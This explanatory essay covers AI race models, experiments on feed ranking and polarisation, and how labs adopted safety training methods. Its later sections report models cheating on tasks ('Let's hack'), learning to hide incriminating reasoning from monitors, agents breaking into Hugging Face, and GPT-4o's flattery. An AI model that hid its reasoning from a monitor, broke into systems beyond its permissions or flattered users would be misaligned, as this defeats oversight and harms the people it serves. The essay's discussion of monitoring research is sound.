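None of these figures is an estimate for a real lab. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, and chose κ to make them do so. The model therefore cannot be evidence that labs race this hard. The 94% follows largely from the same choice. The model does show that if labs really went that fast in a situation that dangerous, discounting and the externality could not explain it, because together they justify a V of only 0.75%.

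The results are also sensitive to the size of the prize. With κ unchanged and π at 0.25 instead of 0.5, racing labs would put about 8% into research and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. Nobody has measured κ or π.

In some scenarios the model cannot be calibrated. If the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs settle on a 50% research share. Keeping κ at 0.075 in those cases produces an even faster race, so the competitive pressure remains. Calibration also fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. At 10%, a month's delay is worth only 0.63%, and labs would go beyond the 50% share even with no prize to compete for. Gan answers that a forecast for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than one for AI in general, which seems right, but it is not clear how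 much higher.

The labs in this model also gain nothing from serving customers, since only their final position counts. Real labs use revenue to buy computing power and judge products by daily use. The model therefore applies to little beyond the pace of research. It cannot show whether a lab would be at a competitive disadvantage if it changed a chatbot's reward signal or the metric it uses to decide on launches.

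### When rivals can see and respond

In Gan's model, each lab chooses only once, so a promise to slow down would not hold because every lab would gain by breaking it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any moment, and finds that restraint can sometimes sustain itself.

In their model, safety advances at a constant speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Safety can mean alignment research or the readiness of institutions. There is no risk while the leading firm's capability stays within what safety covers. Beyond that point, a disaster may occur, which would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. "Racing" means always advancing at top speed. "Pacing" means, roughly, that the leader advances at the speed of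 safety and lets the other firm catch up, after which both advance together.

What happens depends on the effective hazard, λ, which summarises how dangerous it is to race:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either can be an equilibrium.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

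An equilibrium is a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone. The two limits are easiest to understand when the danger is constant. Racing adds 1 − g to a firm's speed. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and if the danger is smaller than this, they prefer to race even if they could agree to slow down together. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α of growth. If the danger exceeds that, a firm does better by slowing down even if its rival never does.

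Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the hazard falls between the two limits. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. A firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit flow, 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing. Yet both firms would earn more if both paced. Unlike the two labs in the invented example above, they would not gain by breaking the arrangement, provided each expects the other to respond, so they need confidence in each other more than they need an enforcer.

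Pacing can last under a wider range of conditions when safety progresses faster, the danger is greater or firms are more patient. A late start narrows that range. If capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

Secrecy also makes pacing harder. Suppose a rival sees a firm's new model only after a lag of L months. A firm that breaks a slowdown then gains a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival can respond. If the lag is six months and g is ½, the firm gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed work, and it keeps that lead. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. This result also requires the danger to have a ceiling below the upper limit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, could shorten the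 lag by working inside each company and reporting on unreleased models.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* shows that restraint is possible, but not that today's industry can achieve it. Its model has two firms, and safety improves at the same rate whatever they do. No one knows the real values of λ, α or β. Some theorists also doubt that a shared danger restrains anyone. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), failure harms every player, so the harm cancels out when a player compares racing with waiting, and the fear of being second decides the choice. The harm does not cancel out in the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh, because a lab that slows down can make the disaster less likely. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether one lab's caution lowers the risk or a rival would cause the same disaster a little later.

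The models agree more closely on the number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also conclude that risk depends on market structure, but they start from different assumptions. Gan gives every new lab its own computing power, whereas they divide a fixed pool of resources among firms, each of which must split its share between speed and safety. Dividing the pool among more firms moves resources towards speed, so artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks) arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Above a critical number of firms, they all race to build it even though each expects to be worse off if it succeeds.

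Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, commitment devices and a cautious public competitor can each improve matters in some circumstances. The case for mergers needs care because it also suits the largest labs. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. None of these models includes the political harm of leaving a powerful technology to two companies.

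### An experiment with volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race, whereas theory assumes that firms calculate. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and included 338 of them in the main analysis. Each person played a company competing with one other. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

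The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen the unsafe option half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

Players in the 90% and 60% groups both chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time, although the researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90%. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, players chose it 64% of the time. A separate test of how willing people were to gamble did not predict their choices in the race either.

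Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Their odds of choosing it were about 1.8 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. A preregistered version of the analysis found a smaller effect, with odds about 1.3 times as high, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

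The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, each step a player was behind was associated with about 1.3 times the odds of an unsafe choice, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. The association was barely significant in one full model (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated association was reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose the unsafe option again. The rules also gave players who were behind a sensible reason to take risks, since only players who won or tied could suffer a setback.

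Firms differ from these volunteers. They have boards, lawyers and reputations, and they decide over months, with far more than a few pounds at stake. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so it left out harm to others, the feature that matters most in the race models. No group played without a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition itself made people less careful. It does give some reason to expect that decision-makers will react more to a rival's latest move than to a stated level of risk. OpenAI's "code red" after the release of Gemini 3 fits that pattern, though the order was about improving its models, not cutting safety tests.

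### When competition pays for safety

Rivalry can also raise spending on safety, as it does among the travel agencies in Tsoy's model, which gives a way to work out by how much. The value of a cost cut to the agency that makes it, divided by its value to the whole industry, is

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, is how interchangeable their services are. With three agencies and γ at 0.5, the ratio is 1.67. If β, which determines how quickly extra safety data reduce errors, equals 1, the amount of data rises with the square root of this. Each agency's chatbot then gets about 29% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profits. Taking business from rivals is also what drives Gan's race, but here reliability wins the business, whereas in Gan's model speed does.

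But more competition is not always better. With ten agencies instead of three and everything else unchanged, each would use about 28% less safety data, because each would sell less and so gain less from a lower error rate.

The provider may still spend too little on safety. The agencies together may be willing to pay for more safety than they get, but each negotiates its fee separately, so they do not pool the money. In Tsoy's model, a provider that charges a flat subscription earns more and invests more in safety than one that charges by the amount of text processed. If that holds in practice, a provider could switch to a flat subscription on its own and earn more.

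All this applies only to everyday errors, which harm the firm that makes them and happen often enough for it to see whether more safety data reduce them. A catastrophe harms careful and careless firms alike, and nobody can switch to a safer supplier afterwards. Tsoy also assumes that no agency can use the model to drive the others out of business, which excludes the kind of lasting lead that Gan's labs are racing for. The two results are compatible because they concern different harms and prizes.

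### Sorting a proposed change

A first estimate needs only three amounts. Let s be what the company would save or earn from the change if every competitor made it too, d the direct cost, and l what the company would lose to rivals by going alone. If s is greater than d + l, the company can make the change alone at a profit. If s is greater than d but less than d + l, competition is the obstacle. If s is less than d, the change would not pay even if everyone made it, so competitors would not want to agree to it, and the pressure to change has to come from elsewhere. When a change wins customers from rivals, as with Tsoy's agencies, l is negative and the company may go further alone than others in the industry would like.

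Suppose a chatbot company is considering a slower, more careful default model that would save $5 million in refunds and complaints but cost $3 million in computing power. If the company would lose $4 million of subscriptions to rivals by switching alone, it would end up $2 million worse off, whereas it would gain $2 million if every company switched. If it would lose only $1 million of subscriptions, it would gain $1 million by switching alone and would not need to wait for its rivals.

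Companies seldom publish such amounts, but these questions help to estimate them:

1. Has the company lost customers to a rival, or has one of its own metrics fallen? The ChatGPT router reportedly reduced daily use, but no published figure shows that people moved to another chatbot. Facebook's condition for a healthier feed likewise concerned its own MSI score. In such cases a new internal target may be enough.
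2. Who suffers if nothing changes? When paying customers notice the harm, competition may favour the change. When it falls on third parties or on everyone, little of it enters s.
3. How long would the disadvantage last? A customer who leaves this month may return the next, but a research lead can last. In Gan's model, halving κ reduces the racing labs' research share from 50% to 8%.
4. Would managers want the change if every rival made it on the same day? If they would not, competition is not their real objection.
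5. How soon would rivals see the change, and would they match it? If they would see it quickly and follow, l may be small or brief. If they could pretend to follow, it may be large.
6. How great do the decision-makers think the danger is? In both Gan's model and that of Fudenberg and Koh, labs that face a low risk hurry even without a contest. Better evidence of danger may then achieve more than an agreement.

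By these tests, a company that sells a model to businesses can do most work on reducing the model's ordinary errors without waiting for its competitors. A company can also do at least some work on flattery this way, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. Holding back a more capable model for many months of safety research is the clearest case of a change that puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, at least if an early lead lasts.

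For many product changes, it is harder to tell whether competition blocks them. Reminders to take a break from a very long ChatGPT session might drive away the company's most active users or hardly any users, and the people they would help may not want them. A trial is better than a model for changes like this. An A/B test can measure how much use falls and how many people stop coming back, but not how rivals would respond. A short test will also miss any trust that the company gains slowly.

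## Proposing and testing a different objective for a content feed

A social media feed is a convenient place to try out a different objective, because a company can compare two rankings in an A/B test. Most large platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement. For each post, a program estimates the probability that this particular user will like it, comment on it and so on, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10:

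holiday photo: (1 × 0.20) + (10 × 0.01) = 0.30

political insult: (1 × 0.08) + (10 × 0.04) = 0.48

The user is more likely to like the photo, but the feed ranks the insult first because it is more likely to draw a comment. Real formulas often have hundreds more terms. Changing a feed's objective usually means proposing different weights or an additional term.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) sets out what staff from seven large platforms and outside researchers agreed on after a day-long workshop, with public evidence for each point, much of it from leaked Facebook documents. Several platforms had kept some users for months or years on a roughly chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Those users spent much less time on the platform and returned less often. In a three-month experiment in 2020, such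 a feed reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. People in Twitter's chronological group, which dates from 2016, saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

These comparisons test more than engagement ranking, because the ranked feeds also contained quality terms and the chronological ones kept some filters. They still explain why platforms rank as they do, and they show that removing the ranking is a poor remedy. In the 2020 experiment, switching users to a chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

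### Signals other than engagement

A post's quality score is the same for every viewer. It may come from paid raters, from a program trained on their ratings, or from a simple rule, such as a penalty for websites that exist mainly to show advertisements. In the example above, if the photo's quality is 0.9 and the insult's is 0.2, adding quality to the formula with a weight of 0.3 puts the photo ahead by 0.57 to 0.54. The top post now has 0.18 less predicted engagement, so the company benefits only if people value the better feed enough to keep returning.

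Ranking for quality often increases engagement, but slowly. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising. Facebook did the reverse, removing many quality terms for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before launch, according to Cunningham and colleagues, so a quality term can fail the test even though it would have increased engagement later. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, said in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that it is hard to persuade someone that a change which hurts their current metrics will look good in two years.

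An item-level survey asks a random sample of users about a particular post, for instance whether it was worth their time. The company trains a model to predict the answers and uses the predictions in ranking, just as it uses predicted clicks. This helps because people also click on things they later regret. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. The predictions can be weak, and one platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, where 1 would be perfect. They can still be useful. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

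Bridging means favouring posts that people on both sides of a political divide approve of. One method scores each post by the lower of the two sides' ratings. A post that Democrats rate 5 and Republicans rate 2 has a higher average than a post that both rate 3, but a lower bridging score. Facebook found in 2020 that comments that appealed to a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that appealed to one side. X, formerly Twitter, uses a related rule to choose which Community Notes to show, the corrections that users attach to misleading posts.

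At most a few per cent of users adjust their feeds with the controls provided, apart from following accounts. According to a Meta document quoted in a court case, only 0.72% of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to switch the setting on, whereas 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Controls are more useful as a source of data. Facebook used clicks on the small cross that dismisses a post to predict what people would dislike, which reduced inflammatory viral content by 8% to 10%.

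In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues considered surveys and better quality scores the most promising alternatives, but knew of no clear public evidence that surveys improve retention. They also found that ranking changes usually moved broad attitudes, such as hostility between parties, by less than 0.05 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) Experiments published since are relevant to both points.

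### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest independent test so far began as an open competition. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms that might improve relations between political groups, and a panel of academics judged the entries. The organisers chose three and added two of their own, built on software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped fund the work.

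They then recruited Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer and asked them to install a browser extension. When a participant opened a feed, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the page appeared. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so a slower page could not explain any difference between the groups. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included a presidential election. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and were included in the analysis.

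The main outcome was affective polarisation, which is dislike of people who support the other party. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards each party's voters, from 0 to 100 degrees, and how comfortable they were with having friends from each. A second index covered their experience of the platforms, including whether they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them badly. The table gives changes relative to the control group in standard deviations, with an asterisk where p is below 0.05:

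| Ranker | What it did | Polarisation | User experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments with traits such as compassion and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults, outrage and similar material | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
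| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones predicted to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news sources of varied politics | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

The combined effect on polarisation included a 1.5-degree fall in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over four decades, so the fall is equivalent to undoing about two and a half years of growth. People became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues also report a small rise in general trust in other people, but no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. Knowledge of the news did not change significantly either, even with the ranker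 that added news.

The polarisation result is less secure than the sample size might suggest. Stray and colleagues named ten main outcomes in advance, and the more outcomes researchers test, the more likely it is that one will look significant by chance. The published estimate and its margin of error imply a p-value of about 0.02 for polarisation. A strict correction for ten outcomes would require a p-value below 0.005. The decline in user experience meets that threshold, but the fall in polarisation does not. Such a correction is severe when outcomes are related. The estimates for all five rankers also point to lower polarisation, but they share one control group, so they provide less support than five independent results would.

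The experiment also does not settle whether bridging works. Two of the rankers with "bridging" in their names scored posts on how they were written, not on who approved of them. Diverse Approval came closer to the original idea, but it relied on a language model's predictions of what average Republicans and Democrats would find valuable, and the researchers did not systematically check those predictions. Diverse Approval also had the smallest estimated effect of the five.

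### Whether engagement suffered

The paper's full title claims that the rankers reduced polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement". Average active time rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X, but fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook (about two and a quarter hours per user over a year) and 0.2 minutes on Reddit. The claim is therefore true of one platform out of three, and because different companies own them, X's gain does not offset Facebook's loss. The abstract concludes more cautiously that bridging content need not conflict with a business based on engagement.

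The rise on X does support that narrower conclusion. It suggests that a platform's existing ranking is not always the best one even for time spent, so some improvements may not reduce engagement. But the organisers admit in their announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* (Prosocial Ranking Challenge), that they do not know why X differed. Diverse Approval was an exception and significantly reduced time on X.

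Time spent also matters less to platforms than long-run retention. Stray and colleagues argue that users adjust to a new ranking within about three months, so their experiment probably captured its lasting effects. Facebook's test without quality terms gives reason to doubt this, because activity was up after one month but down after two years. The three rankers that inserted posts also started on Facebook only on October 21, less than three months before the final survey opened on January 10.

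The worse user experience could eventually drive people away, or it could be a fault that ordinary product work would fix. The organisers suggest that people may find more news about the other party unpleasant, and note that they had no cycle of user testing to refine the rankers. Someone choosing among the five for a real platform would probably start with Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, which reduced polarisation without a significant decline in experience, although Stray and colleagues could not show statistically that it was better than Uprank Bridging alone.

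### Comparison with earlier experiments

The closest earlier experiment, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), took place on X in the summer of 2024. It used a language model to check political posts for eight signs of hostility or contempt for democracy, including support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of these signs counted as hostile. After three days of ordinary use, a browser extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added extra ones for another, and each group had its own control group. The ten-day experiment was completed by 1,256 people.

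People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. The confidence intervals were wide, with the first running from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. While people were reading, anger and sadness also fell among those who saw fewer hostile posts and rose among those who saw more, but the survey afterwards showed no lasting effect on emotions.

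Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5 degrees as similar to this result, but the two figures measure different things. Piccardi and colleagues report only warmth towards the other party. The 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. Part of that change comes from people cooling towards their own side, so the warming towards opponents must have been smaller than 1.5. A weaker effect would not be surprising, because Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, excluded people who saw little politics, and told participants to use X only in a web browser. In the longer experiment, people could still use their phones, where their feeds had not changed.

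The first version of this paper reported no significant change in engagement. The group with fewer hostile posts opened X 1.49 times a day, compared with 1.53 in its control group. After the journal *Science* published the study in 2025, The Decoder reported in *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* that people shown fewer hostile posts had spent less time on the platform and given fewer likes. ScienceBlog added that they engaged at a slightly higher rate with the posts they did see. In the other experiment on X, by contrast, most of the rankers increased time spent.

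During the 2020 election, Meta and academic researchers ran separate experiments on Facebook and Instagram with chronological feeds, fewer reshared posts, and fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. They found no detectable effect on polarisation. The organisers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge think results differed between studies most likely because each team changed different things. A chronological feed does not demote contemptuous posts, and a post from the other side can just as easily be an insult as an argument. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly, and the two most successful rankers of 2024 either demoted such posts or added reliable news.

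Another explanation is that the results do not conflict. An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is well within the range that Cunningham and colleagues describe as hard to detect, so the Meta experiments may have missed effects of this size. All of these experiments also changed only some users' feeds. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, politicians and publishers might adapt their writing to it, and users might share less hostile material. Stray and colleagues expect this to make the benefit larger. That is plausible, but writers could also learn to imitate whatever the new formula rewards.

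A smaller experiment tested bridging with real votes. *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, from the University of Copenhagen, describes how 500 liberals and conservatives voted on short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 people then saw three posts on each topic, chosen in various ways, and stated their beliefs before and after. Posts that both sides had approved increased agreement in some cases. Posts popular with a reader's own side left people's beliefs more polarised and less accurate than any other selection did, yet people rated them more insightful. Three posts on a topic are much less than a real feed, but the result shows a risk in relying on surveys. A company that ranked posts by how insightful people found them would have picked the selection that misled people most.

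### A survey signal that served the business

Meta has since supplied some of the evidence on surveys and retention that was missing in 2024. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Meta employees, asked people who had just been shown a video how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The survey gathered 63,708 answers in 18 countries. A model that used people's recent behaviour to predict whether they would return the next day was 78% accurate, and adding their answers raised this to 83%. Adding answers about whether the video was worth their time, or matched their interests, made no significant difference.

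Since the company cannot question everyone about every video, the team trained a second model to estimate the probability, p, that a user would say they were likely to return. The ranking formula then became

final score = existing score + boost − demotion

A video's score receives a fixed boost if p is above 0.76. If p is below 0.38, the score falls by β × (0.38 − p), where β is a weight between 0 and 1 that the company sets. If β is 0.5 and p is 0.18, the score falls by 0.10. The score does not change when p is between the two thresholds, so uncertain predictions have no effect.

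In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points. Likes increased slightly and people skipped fewer videos. Reports of bad content fell by 1.36%, and clicks on "not interested" by 2.6%. The rise in sessions is tiny and could be close to zero, but even small gains can matter to a company with very many users. A manager could approve this change without giving up anything the company measures.

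However, the survey questions are about returning to the platform, which is the company's goal. The survey is a better proxy for retention than a like, and the fall in complaints suggests that users benefited too, but the researchers did not test whether people were better off. A video that feeds a compulsion might score well. Bakhshi and colleagues also listed only the changes that reached statistical significance. The abstract of the published version, *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), uses the phrase "short-horizon retention outcomes", which is a fairer description than the title's "long-term user value".

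### What platforms have kept

Quality scores and item-level surveys have lasted best. Google has long paid people to rate search results, YouTube predicts which videos users would call sensational or authoritative, and Facebook and Instagram have both described using surveys in ranking. Some of these terms may not improve retention, because companies also adopt them to satisfy advertisers, regulators and app stores, or because they think it is right. Platforms have also limited engagement ranking for particular subjects. Facebook has modified its ranking of political and health content, and two companies at the 2024 workshop said they had too.

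Bridging is well established in Community Notes but used much less in feeds. Facebook has used the diversity of the people who engage with a source as one of many quality signals, and Meta formerly used a bridging signal to rank comments. No major platform is known to have adopted the rankers from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Several of the project's members are building GreenEarth, open-source software that would offer feeds of this kind to users of Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders supply ranking algorithms.

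Chronological ranking has been the least successful alternative to ranking by predicted engagement. Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, LinkedIn and Reddit all made predicted engagement the default, and few people switch back when they can. On Twitter in 2022, between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the ranked feed. A reform that only adds an optional setting would therefore probably change little.

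### Making the proposal

The outcomes in a proposal should include at least one that the company already tracks, such as sessions, user reports or "worth your time" scores. Product managers have no target for affective polarisation and may regard it as someone else's problem. Narrow harms are also easier to reduce than broad ones. One platform at the workshop said it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers but found it very difficult to improve general well-being.

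Small effects also require large groups. For a simple comparison with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs roughly

15.7 / d²

people, where d is the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.05 requires about 6,300 people in each group, and an effect of 0.03 about 17,400. Comparing people with their own earlier answers, as Stray and colleagues did, reduces the number.

An outsider can run such an experiment without the platform's permission, according to a EurekAlert! release about the X study. But it is expensive and works only in web browsers. Stray and colleagues had to contact more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment. An outside trial is best for showing that a ranking is workable and probably beneficial. Only the company can test the ranking on phones, where most people use social media, and track retention for years.

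Two weeks is enough to find a serious fault, but three months is a more reasonable minimum for judging a change in quality. Some companies already keep a comparison group on the old version for six to 12 months after a launch, and a proposer can ask for the same. The proposer and the company should agree at the start how large an early loss is tolerable. Judging by YouTube's experience, a 0.5% fall in watch time at three weeks would not be a reason to stop the test.

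The proposer should also preregister the test by writing down the outcomes and the method of analysis before seeing any results. Otherwise each side can later pick the metric that suits it. Inside a company, a dated memo to the people who will decide on the launch would be enough. Stray and colleagues registered their plan publicly and listed their departures from it. They disclosed, for example, that a software fault had made one of their main engagement measures unusable on Facebook.

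Finally, the proposal should state how much use each product would lose, as a percentage of its current use, and any decline in users' reported satisfaction. A manager who discovers a loss that the proposer left out will distrust the rest of the proposal. If use is still down after several months, the company will need another reason to accept the loss.

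## Getting an AI lab to adopt a different training method

Replacing a training method takes longer and costs more than changing the weights in a feed's ranking formula, because the lab has to train a model again to see the result. A company can change ranking weights in an afternoon and change them back the next day. Outsiders can also rarely test a new training method on a model as large as the lab's. Labs have still adopted methods that researchers proposed, most readily when the method made the product more useful as well as safer.

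### What a safer method costs

The safety cost of a method is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up by using it. Researchers often call it the alignment tax. Suppose a lab's model scores 100 on a test that customers watch, and a safer training method would lower the score by 2%, to 98. If the nearest rival scores 99, the lab falls from first place to second. If the rival scores 90, the lab still leads by 8 points. In general, a leader with score A stays ahead of a rival with score B as long as the cost, as a fraction of A, is below

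1 − B/A

This limit is 1% in the first case and 10% in the second. Someone proposing a new method cannot change the gap between rivals but may be able to reduce the drop in performance, or show that it occurs on tasks few customers care about. The drop also delays the lab, by two months if it loses two points and its scores normally rise by one point a month.

Labs do sometimes make large sacrifices. In August 2026 OpenAI said that a significant number of training and testing jobs for GPT-6 Astra, then its unreleased flagship, would remain paused until it could move them to more secure systems. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's monitoring of its own systems at 20%. But both came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, so they are weak evidence of what a lab will sacrifice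 before anything goes wrong.

### How labs came to learn from human preferences

Researchers who train a system by reinforcement learning once had to write the reward as a formula. This is easy when the goal is a high score in a video game, but nobody knows a formula for a graceful backflip or a helpful answer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed learning the reward from people's choices. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, gives each clip a score, r₁ or r₂, and predicts that the person will choose the first with probability

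e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

If two options score 2 and 1, the program predicts a 73% chance that a person will choose the first. The program adjusts its scores when people's choices differ from its predictions, and the system then trains to earn high scores. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

The method reached a large product through InstructGPT, which Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022. It replaced GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text and might answer a question with more questions. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. They preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training for the largest version took less than 2% of the computing power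 used to train GPT-3.

The first versions trained this way did worse on some standard tests of reading and translation, but the team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in. Because the remaining loss was small and the product was much better, OpenAI had strong reason to adopt the method, and it used the same approach for ChatGPT later that year. Christiano and several co-authors were safety researchers, but the method spread because it produced something customers could use. It also made flattery like GPT-4o's possible.

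### Training against written principles

Preference learning needs many human judgements, and the people who judge harmful answers have to read them. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a model to judge harm instead. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against written principles, and rewrites it. It is then trained on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replace human judgements about harm. Anthropic still used human judgements of helpfulness.

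This replaced tens of thousands of human labels, and a lab that wants different behaviour can edit a principle and generate new labels instead of retraining its contractors. The resulting model was also less evasive, and usually explained why it would not help, while earlier models had simply declined. Anthropic again had commercial reasons to switch.

Written principles also let outsiders compare a model's behaviour with what its developer intended. Anthropic published its principles in 2023 and a much longer constitution in January 2026. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI described "deliberative alignment", which teaches reasoning models the text of its safety rules and trains them to consult those rules before answering.

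By 2026 labs were combining these methods. A lab trains a model to predict text, then trains it on sample answers, then applies reinforcement learning. The scores used in reinforcement learning come from reward models, automatic checks such as whether a program passes its tests, and graders, which are language models that read a transcript and mark it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that its alignment work on Astra ranged from the mix of pretraining data to grading during reinforcement learning. Labs don't publish the full recipe, so outsiders can't tell how much each part contributes.

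### Asking labs to leave something alone

Some proposals ask a lab not to use a method. Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps in a "chain of thought". *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) urged labs to keep these steps readable, because an automated monitor can search them for signs of misbehaviour. Models that were about to cheat on a task had written phrases such as "Let's hack".

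This is possible partly because labs usually reward only the final answer, so training puts little pressure on a model to tidy up its reasoning. The other reason is that most language models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text they write. A long chain of reasoning needs more steps than that, so the model has to write some of them down and read them back. Korbak and colleagues did not claim that the written reasoning is complete, and they warned that some dangerous acts may require little reasoning.

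They also described how labs could lose this advantage. If a grader penalises incriminating reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out and misbehave anyway. Very large-scale training may let the written reasoning drift away from ordinary English, and new designs may let models do more of their reasoning internally. They therefore asked labs to measure monitorability (how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour), publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. They allowed exceptions, such as accepting a small loss of monitorability in return for a dramatic improvement in alignment. They made no recommendation about showing the reasoning to users, because a company might then train it to look harmless.

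OpenAI has done much of this. It added monitorability results to the system cards of several earlier models and released test data and code so that other labs could report theirs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment.

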